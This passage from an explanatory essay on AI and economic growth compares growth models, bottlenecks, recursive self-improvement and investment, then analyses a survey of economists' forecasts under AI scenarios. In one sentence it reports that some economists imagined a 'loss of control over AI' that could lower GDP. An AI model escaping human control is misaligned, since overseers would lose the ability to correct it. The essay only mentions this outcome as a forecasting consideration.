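with each amount measured relative to where it started. At first both amounts are 1, and so is output. Then AI makes paperwork free. The economy can have as much of it as anyone wants, so 1/paperwork shrinks to almost nothing. If the former clerks don't move into repairs, the amount of repairs is still 1, and output is 1 ÷ ½ = 2. If they all become repairers, the amount of repairs doubles and output is 1 ÷ ¼ = 4. After that, more paperwork achieves nothing. Everyone is waiting for a repairer.

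At an elasticity of 1, the formula changes to the square root of paperwork times repairs, and there is no ceiling:

| Paperwork, compared with the start | Output at 0.5, nobody moves | Output at 0.5, everyone moves | Output at 1, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 100 |

People who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth often base their argument on this ceiling. They call it a Baumol effect, in which some things become cheap and spending shifts to whatever is still expensive, where progress is slow.

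The bottleneck argument holds for a fixed list of automated tasks, but the ceiling on output rises as AI learns to do more tasks. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, if 90% of tasks become free, output can rise tenfold if no displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and a hundredfold if they all do. If automation went from none to 90% of tasks over twenty years, output would grow by an average of 12% a year in the first case and 26% in the second, even with a bottleneck the whole time.

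Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised to find, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, that growth in GATE may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. An unusually optimistic elasticity can't be the reason, because GATE's default is about 0.6, close to the 0.5 in the model by Korinek and colleagues. The result depends more on how fast automation happens than on how far it can eventually raise output. At an elasticity of 0.6, and with workers free to move, automating 30% of tasks can raise the economy's labour input about 2.5-fold. If that happens in five years and capital keeps pace, growth is about 20% a year. If it takes twenty years, growth is under 5%.

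Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model. They assumed that no worker changes task, that investors are unsure how far automation can go, and that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. With all three assumptions, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

That is a serious answer to the claim that bottlenecks alone will keep growth normal. But critics have complained that GATE has no separate stage in which firms slowly learn to use AI. The model's planner puts AI to work on a task as soon as it is capable and cheap enough. A skeptic can accept everything in GATE about bottlenecks and still expect ordinary growth because they think adoption will take decades.

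In Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome depends on whether human labor ever stops being a bottleneck. Tasks vary in complexity, and machines take over the simpler ones first. In the business-as-usual scenario, complexity has no upper limit, so there are always tasks left for people. In another scenario, complexity has a limit that machines reach within twenty years. Growth then rises to about 18%, but wages collapse. Repairers, for example, are scarce and well paid as long as repairs need people, but once machines can do repairs, no employer will pay a repairer more than the machine costs. Korinek and Suh assume that everyone still has a job, so workers are harmed only through lower wages.

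### AI that improves AI

GATE includes research on chips and AI software, but in the model AI doesn't speed up science in the rest of the economy. Research has a much larger role in Davidson and colleagues' model, where progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the simulation with the six-year result, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

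No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. The model can't show what that would be or when it would happen.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a process can sustain itself. Suppose a company's algorithms become twice as efficient. To keep improving them at the same percentage rate, its researchers must find improvements twice as large each year. Progress slows if the better algorithms help them find only 1.9 times as much, but speeds up at 2.1 times, even with no extra staff or chips.

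Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they make AI more capable, which makes it a better research assistant. Take some invented numbers. A 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the flow of discoveries by 0.4%, and it also makes AI 0.8% more capable. If each 1% of capability adds 0.5% to research output, the total effect is

0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8

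This total is below 1, so progress gradually slows. If each 1% increase in capability adds 1% to research output, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over a ten-point rise, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it four times as productive.

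They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but has been getting stronger. The 9% rests on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which may overstate AI's effect on research. An engineer who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it. Cunningham and colleagues list this shortage of computing power among the things that could slow the loop, along with too little good data and AI's lack of "taste" in choosing what to investigate. AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at other work, in which case the wider economy might hardly change.

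These findings are compatible with those of Davidson and colleagues, and Basil Halperin worked on both papers. Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts from complete automation of software research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the effect is when people still do much of the work.

Moving from partial to complete automation could raise growth substantially. In Sytsma's simulations, economies in which AI agents make up 10% to 50% of researchers gain little. Where agents make up more than 90%, Agent World grows over 15 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. In his model, the number of human researchers grows slowly while ideas get harder to find, so it takes a very large number of AI researchers to more than offset these effects.

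Researchers are uncertain about these loops even in the automated case. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone could keep progress accelerating, 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips alone. These figures are judgements rather than model results. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economic literature, similarly find that automating research alone may not transform growth, while fully automating production would do so under a much wider range of assumptions.

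### How fast investment can grow

In Agent World, AI can substitute for people in any kind of work, so no task becomes a bottleneck. Average growth is 5.8%, far below the growth in GATE, even though GATE includes bottlenecks.

Much of the difference probably comes from investment. Sytsma assumes that society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on new computing hardware. In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses investment to maximise people's consumption over all future years, and in the default version knows exactly how automation will unfold. This planner spends enormous sums early on, because the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year and getting AI to do all that work sooner is worth giving up a great deal of consumption now.

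Epoch AI did include a penalty for haste:

total cost = new capital + a × (new capital)² ÷ (2 × existing capital)

Here *a* measures how hard it is to expand quickly. If *a* is 4 and existing capital is 100, adding 10 units costs 12, or 1.2 per unit, while adding 50 units costs 100, or 2 per unit.

Even with this penalty, the planner immediately spends about 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI itself describes as unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho compare the model's best level of investment for 2025, $25 trillion, with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. They suggest that the world may be investing far too little, but accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

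The second explanation seems stronger. When Potlogea and Ho assumed that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, initial investment barely changed. Adding investors' uncertainty lowered it to about 15% of world output, still far above anything that has happened. Investment produces much of the model's growth, so such a large error in first-year investment leaves little reason to trust its growth rates. Epoch AI states that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and recommends using the model for general patterns instead of exact numbers.

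Sytsma's investment range is more realistic, but other inputs, such as the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support, are close to guesswork. He ran 1,000 simulations in which this number varied by a factor of 1,000. This number and the share of GDP spent on computing hardware were the two best predictors of how much faster Agent World grew.

Such wide ranges also make the averages misleading. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. But the median growth rates, 4.6% in Agent World and roughly 2% in Tool World, imply an economy only about 1.7 times as large. A few simulations with very high growth pull the average up.

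### Physical work

GATE ranks tasks by how much computing power AI needs to perform them, without distinguishing cognitive tasks, such as writing a contract, from physical ones, such as fitting a boiler. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction probably matters a great deal, since AI has made slower progress in the physical world. But it found no good data on what robots would cost or how productive they would be, so the model assumes that AI without a body can eventually replace all human labour. Sytsma effectively includes robots by treating each AI worker as a package of computing power and any equipment it needs.

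The formula for paperwork and repairs shows roughly how much this assumption matters. Suppose 60% of all work is cognitive, AI makes it free, and machines can never do the rest. At an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise 2.5-fold if no office workers move into physical jobs, and 6.25-fold if they all do. If that rise is spread over twenty years, output grows by 4.7% or 9.6% a year until the boom ends.

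Growth in the higher case depends on office workers such as accountants becoming competent at manual jobs such as roofing. In the lower case, growth is still more than twice today's rate, so AI could transform the economy without robots, but it couldn't sustain explosive growth for long without them. Trammell and Korinek's strongest result concerns machines that can make more machines, which requires people or machines to mine copper, pour concrete and install cables.

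### Lost wages and lost spending

Like the model by Korinek and colleagues, most of the growth models in the table can't produce a slump in which laid-off workers spend less and firms lose sales, so their results aren't evidence that lost wages will be harmless. GATE has a single representative household, and the planner invests whatever the household doesn't consume. Korinek and Suh assume full employment, and Sytsma assumes a transition without disruption.

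Suppose a company uses AI to replace staff who earned $100 million a year and spent $95 million of it. The money now goes to the company's owners and its AI supplier, who spend $60 million of it on consumption. Total spending falls by $35 million unless investment rises by that much, which it probably will while technology companies are racing to build data centres. If the layoffs come after the building boom ends, preventing a slump may take lower interest rates or government payments to the people who lost their jobs.

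AI's effect on inflation also depends on whether people anticipate the productivity gains, according to Cunningham's summary of a model by Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements. The same news about AI could lead one family to expect higher pay and buy a car this year, and another to expect redundancy and save.

A slump could make the next few years much worse than the growth models suggest. It has less effect on whether growth eventually explodes, unless it also stops investment in AI.

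### Small or explosive?

Acemoglu bases his argument on what researchers have measured. Early studies of AI at work covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear right answer. Many other tasks depend on context, so he expects smaller savings there and lowers his estimate to less than 0.53% over ten years. He doesn't consider even that worthless, but he calls it "just disappointing relative to the promises" of the industry and the technology press, in a remark that Cunningham quotes.

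Potlogea and Ho argue that AI differs from earlier inventions because an economy could double its stock of AI workers by building more computers, whereas it can't double its human workforce in three years. When a standard growth model includes this difference, growth accelerates, often even after the modeller adds obstacles. They find it hard to understand how anyone can be almost certain that growth won't accelerate. But they aren't certain that it will, and they consider GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, who started the project, has said that he doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

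Acemoglu's estimate and Potlogea and Ho's argument could both be right, the first for 2034 and the second for 2050. Acemoglu's method is better for AI that does a limited set of tasks, because it relies on savings that researchers can observe. It is of little use for AI that can do nearly everything, because it can't account for AI adding to the workforce.

GDP data will take years to show which model is right. In most of Sytsma's simulations, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull away from Tool World, so ordinary growth in 2028 would be compatible with either. Data from AI companies could provide evidence about the mechanisms sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask these companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If a one-point rise in capability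 began to add more than 15% to research productivity, the case for explosive growth would become much stronger.

Prices could help measure the bottlenecks. If the price of contract review halves and clients then spend about 30% less on it in total, the elasticity is near 0.5, and human work elsewhere will soon limit the gains. If they spend as much as before, the elasticity is near 1, and there may be no ceiling on the gains. For physical work, the most useful measure is the full cost of having a robot do an hour of a plumber's or roofer's work, including human supervision.

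## What do experts forecast when told to assume a scenario?

Forecasters can account for the politics and habits that growth models leave out. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts about the American economy from 69 economists, 52 experts who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave an overall forecast for each outcome and a separate one assuming each of three AI scenarios. The survey took about eight hours on average.

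### The respondents and the scenarios

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished. They excluded 26 who didn't meet their criteria. The remaining experts included 69 economists, of whom 24 study AI and 43 study growth and technology. Only two of the economists came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel prizewinners.

The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than the full group invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent. For example, if Europeans supplied 60% of the answers but made up 40% of those invited, each European answer would count as two-thirds of an answer. The weighting lowered the growth forecasts somewhat and made the labour force participation forecasts more extreme. It can't correct for differences in interest, and economists willing to spend eight hours on a survey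 about AI may expect more from AI than those who ignored the invitation.

The three scenarios describe what AI systems can do by 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Shortens years of research to months or even days |
| Office work | Does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all of those that take five days | Surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals, clerical workers and customer service agents |
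| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Washes dishes as fast as a person, and drives anywhere a person can | Assists in any home or factory in the world |

All of this concerns capability, not adoption.

Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best overall match for AI at the end of 2030. On average, economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. The AI experts' averages were almost the same, with 16% for rapid progress. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13% and the public gave it 18%. Individual forecasts varied widely, especially for slow progress. A quarter of economists gave it 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

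### What economists expect

The table shows the median economist's forecasts, with 80% ranges in brackets. Each range runs from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th. Karger and colleagues collected ranges only for the overall forecasts and the rapid scenario.

| | Latest figure | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) |
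| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2030 | 71.2% | 73.2% (69.0–78.0) | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% (69.8–80.4) |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 | | 75.0% (69.0–80.2) | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% (69.9–85.2) |

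Even the rapid scenario's economy has historical parallels. The American economy grew by about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, and wealth concentration was last as high as 80% in the late 1930s. Participation in the labour force was around 55% before women entered it in large numbers. But with an extra percentage point of growth each year, real GDP would be about 25% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the overall forecast.

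Economists expect unemployment of 6% under rapid progress, half the rate in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. But the unemployment rate excludes people who have given up looking for work, and the forecast fall in participation suggests that economists expect many workers to leave the labour force.

The ranges matter at least as much as the medians. The economists' combined distribution for 2050 under rapid progress gives about a 14% probability of a participation rate below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people had stopped working. The median of 55% is also imprecise because there were so few respondents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 50% to 59%.

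Assuming rapid progress, the other groups expect higher growth in the late 2040s, with medians of 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts. Some individual experts forecast growth above 10%, but no group's median comes near the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

For the late 2040s, economists forecast 2.5% growth overall and 3.5% under rapid progress, which has a 14% chance. We can use the averaging rule from the museum example to check what these forecasts imply for the other two scenarios. Rapid progress contributes 0.14 × 3.5 = 0.49 percentage points to the overall figure, so the other two scenarios must contribute the remaining 2.01. Their combined probability is 86%, so their average growth is 2.01 ÷ 0.86, or about 2.3%.

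The economists' actual forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.8% for moderate, which average 2.4% when weighted by their probabilities, a very close match. For wealth in 2050, the three scenarios average 75.0%, exactly the overall forecast. Participation in 2050 fits less well, as the scenarios average 57.6% and the overall forecast is 58.3%.

A gap like this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the rule applies to means and these are medians across different people. Take three invented economists who all follow the rule perfectly:

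| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economist | 10% | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Second economist | 50% | 4% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Third economist | 10% | 10% | 3% | 3.7% |
| Median (mean for the chance) | 23% | 4% | 2% | 3.0% |

Applying the rule to the bottom row gives 0.23 × 4 + 0.77 × 2, or about 2.5%, not 3.0%.

The close fit in the real survey is also partly due to the researchers screening the answers for consistency. They checked whether each respondent's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether the scenario forecasts were compatible with the overall forecast. If not, they invited the respondent to revise the answers, and they removed some forecasts that remained inconsistent. They report that this changed the group results only slightly.

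### Disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Two economists may forecast different growth because one expects better AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose Dora and Emil each forecast growth. To keep the numbers small, neither has any doubt about what growth would be in a given scenario. In the first case they disagree only about AI, and in the second only about its effects:

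| | Disagreement about AI | Disagreement about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | Dora 10%, Emil 50% | Both 30% |
| Growth if rapid | Both 6% | Dora 4%, Emil 8% |
| Growth otherwise | Both 2% | Both 2% |
| Variance from disagreement about AI | 0.64 | 0 |
| Variance from disagreement about effects | 0 | 1.20 |
| Variance from not knowing which scenario will happen | 2.72 | 3.36 |

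In the first case, Dora's mean forecast is 2.4% and Emil's is 4.0%. Each is 0.8 points from their average of 3.2%, and 0.8 squared is 0.64. In the second case, each is 2 points from their average of 6% under rapid progress. Squaring 2 and multiplying by the scenario's 30% chance gives 1.20.

Real forecasters are also unsure what growth would be within each scenario, and this turns out to matter most. For economists' growth forecasts to 2030, the results were:

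| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variance therefore comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what will happen, not from disagreement between them. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy. The pattern is the same for participation and wealth.

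The figure could be as low as 0.3% even if economists disagreed strongly about AI. Suppose Dora and Emil keep their 10% and 50%, but both now expect rapid progress to raise growth by one point instead of four. They disagree about AI as much as before, but the variance from that disagreement falls from 0.64 to 0.04 because it makes less difference to their growth forecasts.

That is roughly the economists' position. They expect growth of 3.3% under rapid progress and about 2.3% otherwise. Even if half of them were certain of rapid progress and half were certain it wouldn't happen, that split would contribute a variance of only 0.25, less than the 0.36 that disagreement about effects already contributes. Disagreement about capability can be a major source of disagreement about growth only among people who think capability would change growth a lot.

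### Cunningham's view

The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite. Karger and colleagues quote him as writing that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve, and less about how quickly it would spread or how easily it could replace human services.

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, complained that most academic forecasts assume no improvement in AI. By his account, Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's effectively extrapolate from what AI can already do, whereas Korinek and Suh assume full automation. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* explains the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures by starting with which jobs AI can automate. ProMarket, an economics publication, attributes such gaps to the different models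 and assumptions behind each estimate, and considers both how much of a job AI can automate and how fast.

Both findings could be right. Cunningham compared researchers who had each chosen what kind of AI to study, while the survey gave everyone the same three kinds. Differences in premises may therefore explain much of the gap between two papers but little of the disagreement among 69 people answering the same question.

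But the survey also contains evidence against a broader version of his claim, that people who work on AI expect more growth because they expect better AI. AI experts gave rapid progress only a slightly higher chance than economists did (16% versus 14%). The two groups differed much more about its effect. Assuming rapid progress, AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s, while economists forecast 3.5%.

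In February 2026, a separate group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the main survey's median, but forecast growth of only 3.0% to 2030 if it happened, slightly below the main survey's 3.3%. The panel's computer scientists gave rapid progress a 15% chance but forecast growth of 5.0% if it happened. On Cunningham's view, the group that thought rapid progress less likely should have forecast lower growth.

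Cunningham noticed that forecasters on Metaculus expected large advances in capability but fairly flat economic trends, and suggested that uncertainty about AI might explain this. Such uncertainty could explain a modest overall forecast, but not the survey's modest forecasts under rapid progress, because respondents were told to assume those capabilities.

### Could the scenarios have produced this result?

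The variance calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario because respondents gave ranges only for rapid progress and overall. It therefore counts economists' wide disagreement about whether progress would be slow or moderate as disagreement about the economy. This error is small because their growth forecasts to 2030 for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points. Even if every economist were certain which of the two would happen if rapid progress didn't, correcting the error would move about 3% of the total variance from disagreement about the economy to disagreement about AI. Disagreement about the economy would still account for about 13%, and disagreement about AI for less than 4%.

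Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two economists could also read the rapid scenario differently, because each scenario combines office work, research and robots. They found that most respondents who departed from the description assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This shared reading limits the disagreement that the wording could create, but it also means that some forecasts for the rapid scenario are really for a milder one.

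The condition that AI must cost no more than a person is harder to dismiss. If a paralegal costs $40 an hour, a law firm saves nothing by replacing her with AI at $40 an hour, but saves 90% at $4 an hour. Both prices satisfy the condition. Two economists who each imagined a different one would give very different growth forecasts, and the calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics.

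The 2030 date causes a different problem for each of the two forecast periods. Respondents had to assume what AI could do by the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029. A respondent who assumed that the most powerful systems arrive in 2030 could sensibly forecast almost normal growth until then. The forecast is also a five-year average, which hides any acceleration. If growth stays at 2.4% for three years, it needs to reach about 4.7% in the remaining two to average 3.3%. Both effects keep the forecasts for rapid progress close to those for the other scenarios, which makes disagreement about AI look unimportant.

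The scenario does not specify how AI develops between 2030 and 2050. One economist may assume that AI stops improving in 2031, and another that it keeps improving itself until 2050. The calculation again counts this disagreement about AI as disagreement about its effects. For participation, the share of variance attributed to disagreement about effects grows from 12% in 2030 to 40% in 2050, and part of the increase may come from different views about AI after 2030.

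The survey is therefore fairly convincing evidence that economists who accept the same description of AI in 2030 can still expect very different economies. It is much weaker evidence that they would disagree as much about an AI whose abilities were fixed for the whole period. A follow-up survey could test this by describing AI's abilities and cost in 2045 and asking about growth over the next five years.

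### Why so little growth?

Economists most often gave slow diffusion as the reason. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity. Firms would have to reorganise, and the economy would need more power stations, chips and data centres. Many also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration, none of which AI would quickly solve.

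A shrinking workforce accounts for part of the modest growth. Under rapid progress, economists expect output per hour to rise by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, about twice the recent rate, while GDP grows by 3.5%. The half-point gap is consistent with total hours worked falling by about 0.5% a year. This is only a rough comparison of medians, but it suggests that economists expect AI to change work more than the GDP figures alone imply.

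Their forecasts of AI use show how much delay they have in mind. In 2024, generative AI assisted about 3% of working hours. By 2030, economists expect it to assist 8% if progress is slow and 24% if it is rapid. They also expect TFP to grow by 1.0% a year under slow progress and 2.0% under rapid progress, a difference of about 5% over five years. The productivity rule that Korinek and colleagues use shows how much AI would have to improve each of those extra hours:

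0.6 × 0.16 × gain = 0.05

The gain is about 0.5 in logarithms, so a worker with AI would get about two-thirds more done. That is close to the 0.45 in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario and well below the 0.80 in their extreme one. A gain of this size seems low for AI that outperforms office workers at almost everything, though it would be a good result for a tool that helps them. The calculation may be unfair to the economists, however, because work that AI does entirely alone isn't counted in anyone's working hours.

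### Have economists taken the assumption seriously?

Some critics think economists haven't really imagined the AI they were told to assume. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), in a blog post, quotes the New York Times correspondent Ben Casselman, who wrote that economists often discussed AI's impact with "a skepticism bordering on dismissiveness". Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, admits that after two years of working on the economics of AI, he felt he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas".

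The forecasts for occupations give this criticism some support. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals and clerical workers, yet economists expect business and analytical jobs to make up 20% to 21% of the labour force in both 2030 and 2050, about the same as today. They expect manual and industrial jobs to fall from about 13% to 8% by 2050. They also ranked occupations by expected job growth to 2030, and the rankings hardly changed when they assumed rapid progress. Slow adoption could explain the 2030 forecasts, but it is a less convincing explanation for 2050, when the economists expect AI to assist 62% of working hours.

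Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently. Someone who sees forty years of growth between 0% and 5% may hesitate to enter 12%. The researchers could measure the effect by hiding the charts from half the respondents.

A low growth forecast doesn't have to mean that an economist expects little to happen, which is a good reply to part of the criticism. In their written explanations for the rapid scenario, some economists described social unrest, large numbers of people leaving work or a loss of control over AI, any of which could lower GDP. One wrote that a catastrophe could reduce growth to zero. These economists had clearly thought about very capable AI, even if their median forecasts look much like those of a colleague who expected AI only to improve office software.

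The economists' low growth forecasts are also hard to attribute to a blind spot peculiar to their field. Superforecasters and AI experts expected faster growth than economists did, but their medians were still far below the explosive growth in some models. This agreement is useful but not decisive evidence. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that were resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a record of forecasting economies in which machines can do most work.

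Financial markets offer weaker support. Cunningham notes that asset prices don't seem to reflect expectations of dramatic effects, and that some economists would expect real interest rates to rise if investors believed transformative AI was coming. But market prices reflect all the futures investors consider possible, so investors may doubt that AI will become that capable, even if they think it would transform the economy if it did.

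A more direct test would be to ask the same economists how fast the economy would grow if every firm that could profit from such AI were already using it. If an economist answered 15%, their 3.5% forecast would depend on slow adoption, but if they still answered 3.5%, they would have to explain what else was limiting growth.

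## Does a forecast under a scenario show what AI would cause?

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid and 2.0% if it is slow. The 1.5-point difference doesn't show how much growth they think rapid progress would cause, though they may well think it would cause all of it. The forecasts can also reflect other conditions that tend to accompany rapid progress. In a world where AI advanced rapidly, for example, investors probably had money to spend and no war cut off the supply of chips. Both would have helped growth even without better AI.

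### A boom that causes both

A small causal diagram shows the problem:

- boom → rapid AI progress
- boom → growth
- rapid AI progress → growth

The boom is a common cause of rapid AI progress and economic growth. It makes rapid progress more likely because companies can raise money for chips and research, and it raises growth directly because people spend more.

Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely. Rapid AI has a 30% chance in a boom and a 10% chance in a slump. Without rapid AI, growth is 3% in a boom and 1% in a slump, and rapid AI adds one point in either. Out of 100 possible futures, we then get:

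| | Futures with rapid AI | Growth | Futures without it | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 15 | 4% | 35 | 3% |
| Slump | 5 | 2% | 45 | 1% |

A forecaster who assumes rapid AI should average over the 20 futures that contain it:

(15 × 4 + 5 × 2) ÷ 20 = 3.5%

For the other 80 futures, the average is

(35 × 3 + 45 × 1) ÷ 80 = 1.9%

AI adds one point in every row of the table, but the forecasts differ by 1.6 points. The other 0.6 points arise because booms are more common with rapid AI, occurring in 75% of those futures compared with 44% of the futures without it.

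To recover the true effect, we hold the background fixed. We compare futures with and without rapid AI within a boom, do the same within a slump, and weight the two differences by how likely a boom and a slump are:

(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) = 1 point

Each figure is useful for a different purpose. A pension fund that knows AI progress is rapid, but knows nothing else about the economy, should expect growth of 3.5%. A finance minister deciding whether to subsidise AI research should use the one-point effect, because a subsidy doesn't cause the boom.

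Deciding what to hold fixed takes judgement. If the boom comes from companies building data centres for AI, it is partly an effect of AI, and holding it fixed would remove some of the benefit we are trying to measure. Investment and AI progress probably each drive the other, so no single correction is right.

The averaging rule from the museum example can't detect the problem. The forecasts of 3.5% and 1.9% average out to 2.2% when weighted by the 20% chance of rapid AI. Now take a respondent who imagines the same mixture of booms and slumps in both cases and changes only the AI. She would forecast 3% with rapid AI and 2% without it, which also gives 2.2%:

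(0.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.2

Her forecasts differ by exactly the causal effect, and they are just as coherent. The survey's growth forecasts also fit together well, but we can't tell from that whether respondents assumed a boom was more likely with the AI. Asking for growth forecasts in all four combinations (boom or slump, with or without the AI) would settle this, but it would make the survey longer.

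### Ten million jobs

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation under rapid progress to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs. They calculated this from the economists' forecasts for two scenarios, and no respondent gave the estimate directly.

Labour force participation was 62% in February 2026. For 2050, the median economist forecasts 55.0% under rapid progress, a fall of 7 points, and 59.2% under slow progress, a fall of 2.8. Karger and colleagues treat the 2.8-point fall as what would happen anyway, mainly through ageing, and attribute the other 4.2 points, or 60% of the fall under rapid progress, to AI. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million because the calculation is so rough.

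They acknowledge in a footnote that this isn't a cleanly identified causal effect, since worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in other ways. We don't know whether the error overstates or understates AI's effect. If a shortage of workers pushed companies to develop automation while an ageing population lowered participation, the subtraction would attribute some of the effect of ageing to AI. A boom would speed up AI while drawing people into work, so the subtraction would miss some of the jobs that AI removed.

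The choice of baseline may matter more. Even in the slow scenario, economists expect generative AI to assist a quarter of all working hours by 2050. Subtracting the slow forecast from the rapid one therefore gives the effect of rapid instead of slow progress, which is smaller than the effect of AI as a whole if slow progress also eliminates jobs. The Congressional Budget Office projects average labor force participation of 62.1% for 2046 to 2050. The rapid forecast is 7.1 points lower, a difference of about 19 million people. That difference would overstate AI's effect if the economists are more pessimistic than the budget office about ageing or immigration.

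The labour force includes people looking for work, so a fall in participation doesn't measure lost jobs. Economists expect unemployment in 2050 to be 5% under slow progress and 6% under rapid progress. Including that difference, about 12 million fewer people would have jobs under rapid progress than under slow. Some of them might not mind, as one economist suggested that AI could make people rich enough to prefer leisure. Someone who retires at 50 on her investments lowers participation as much as someone who gives up looking for work.

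### Six policies, each imagined alone

The survey's policy questions are closer to causal questions. Karger and colleagues asked what growth and participation would be if the United States adopted none of six policies by the end of 2026, and then if it adopted exactly one. They told respondents to consider each policy in isolation and to ignore the political or other conditions under which it might be adopted.

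That instruction matters a great deal for universal basic income, which the median economist gave less than a 1% chance of adoption by the deadline. If the US did adopt it in 2026, something extraordinary would probably have just happened, such as sudden mass layoffs. An ordinary conditional forecast would include the effects of those layoffs, which would make the policy itself look disastrous.

The retraining policy offers people who leave jobs in industries at high risk of automation up to $25,000 a year for courses, for up to two years, paid for by a 0.5% payroll tax. The basic income policy gives every adult citizen $1,000 a month, paid for by a 15% value-added tax. The median economist expected these effects in 2030:

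| | Retraining | Universal basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, all things considered | +0.1 points | 0 |
| Annual growth, rapid AI progress | +0.2 points | 0 |
| Participation, all things considered | +0.5 points | −2 points |
| Participation, rapid AI progress | +1 point | −2 points |
| Economists in favour | 71.8% | 37.4% |

Karger and colleagues equate one percentage point of labour force participation with 2.76 million people, so the basic income would reduce the labour force by about 5.5 million.

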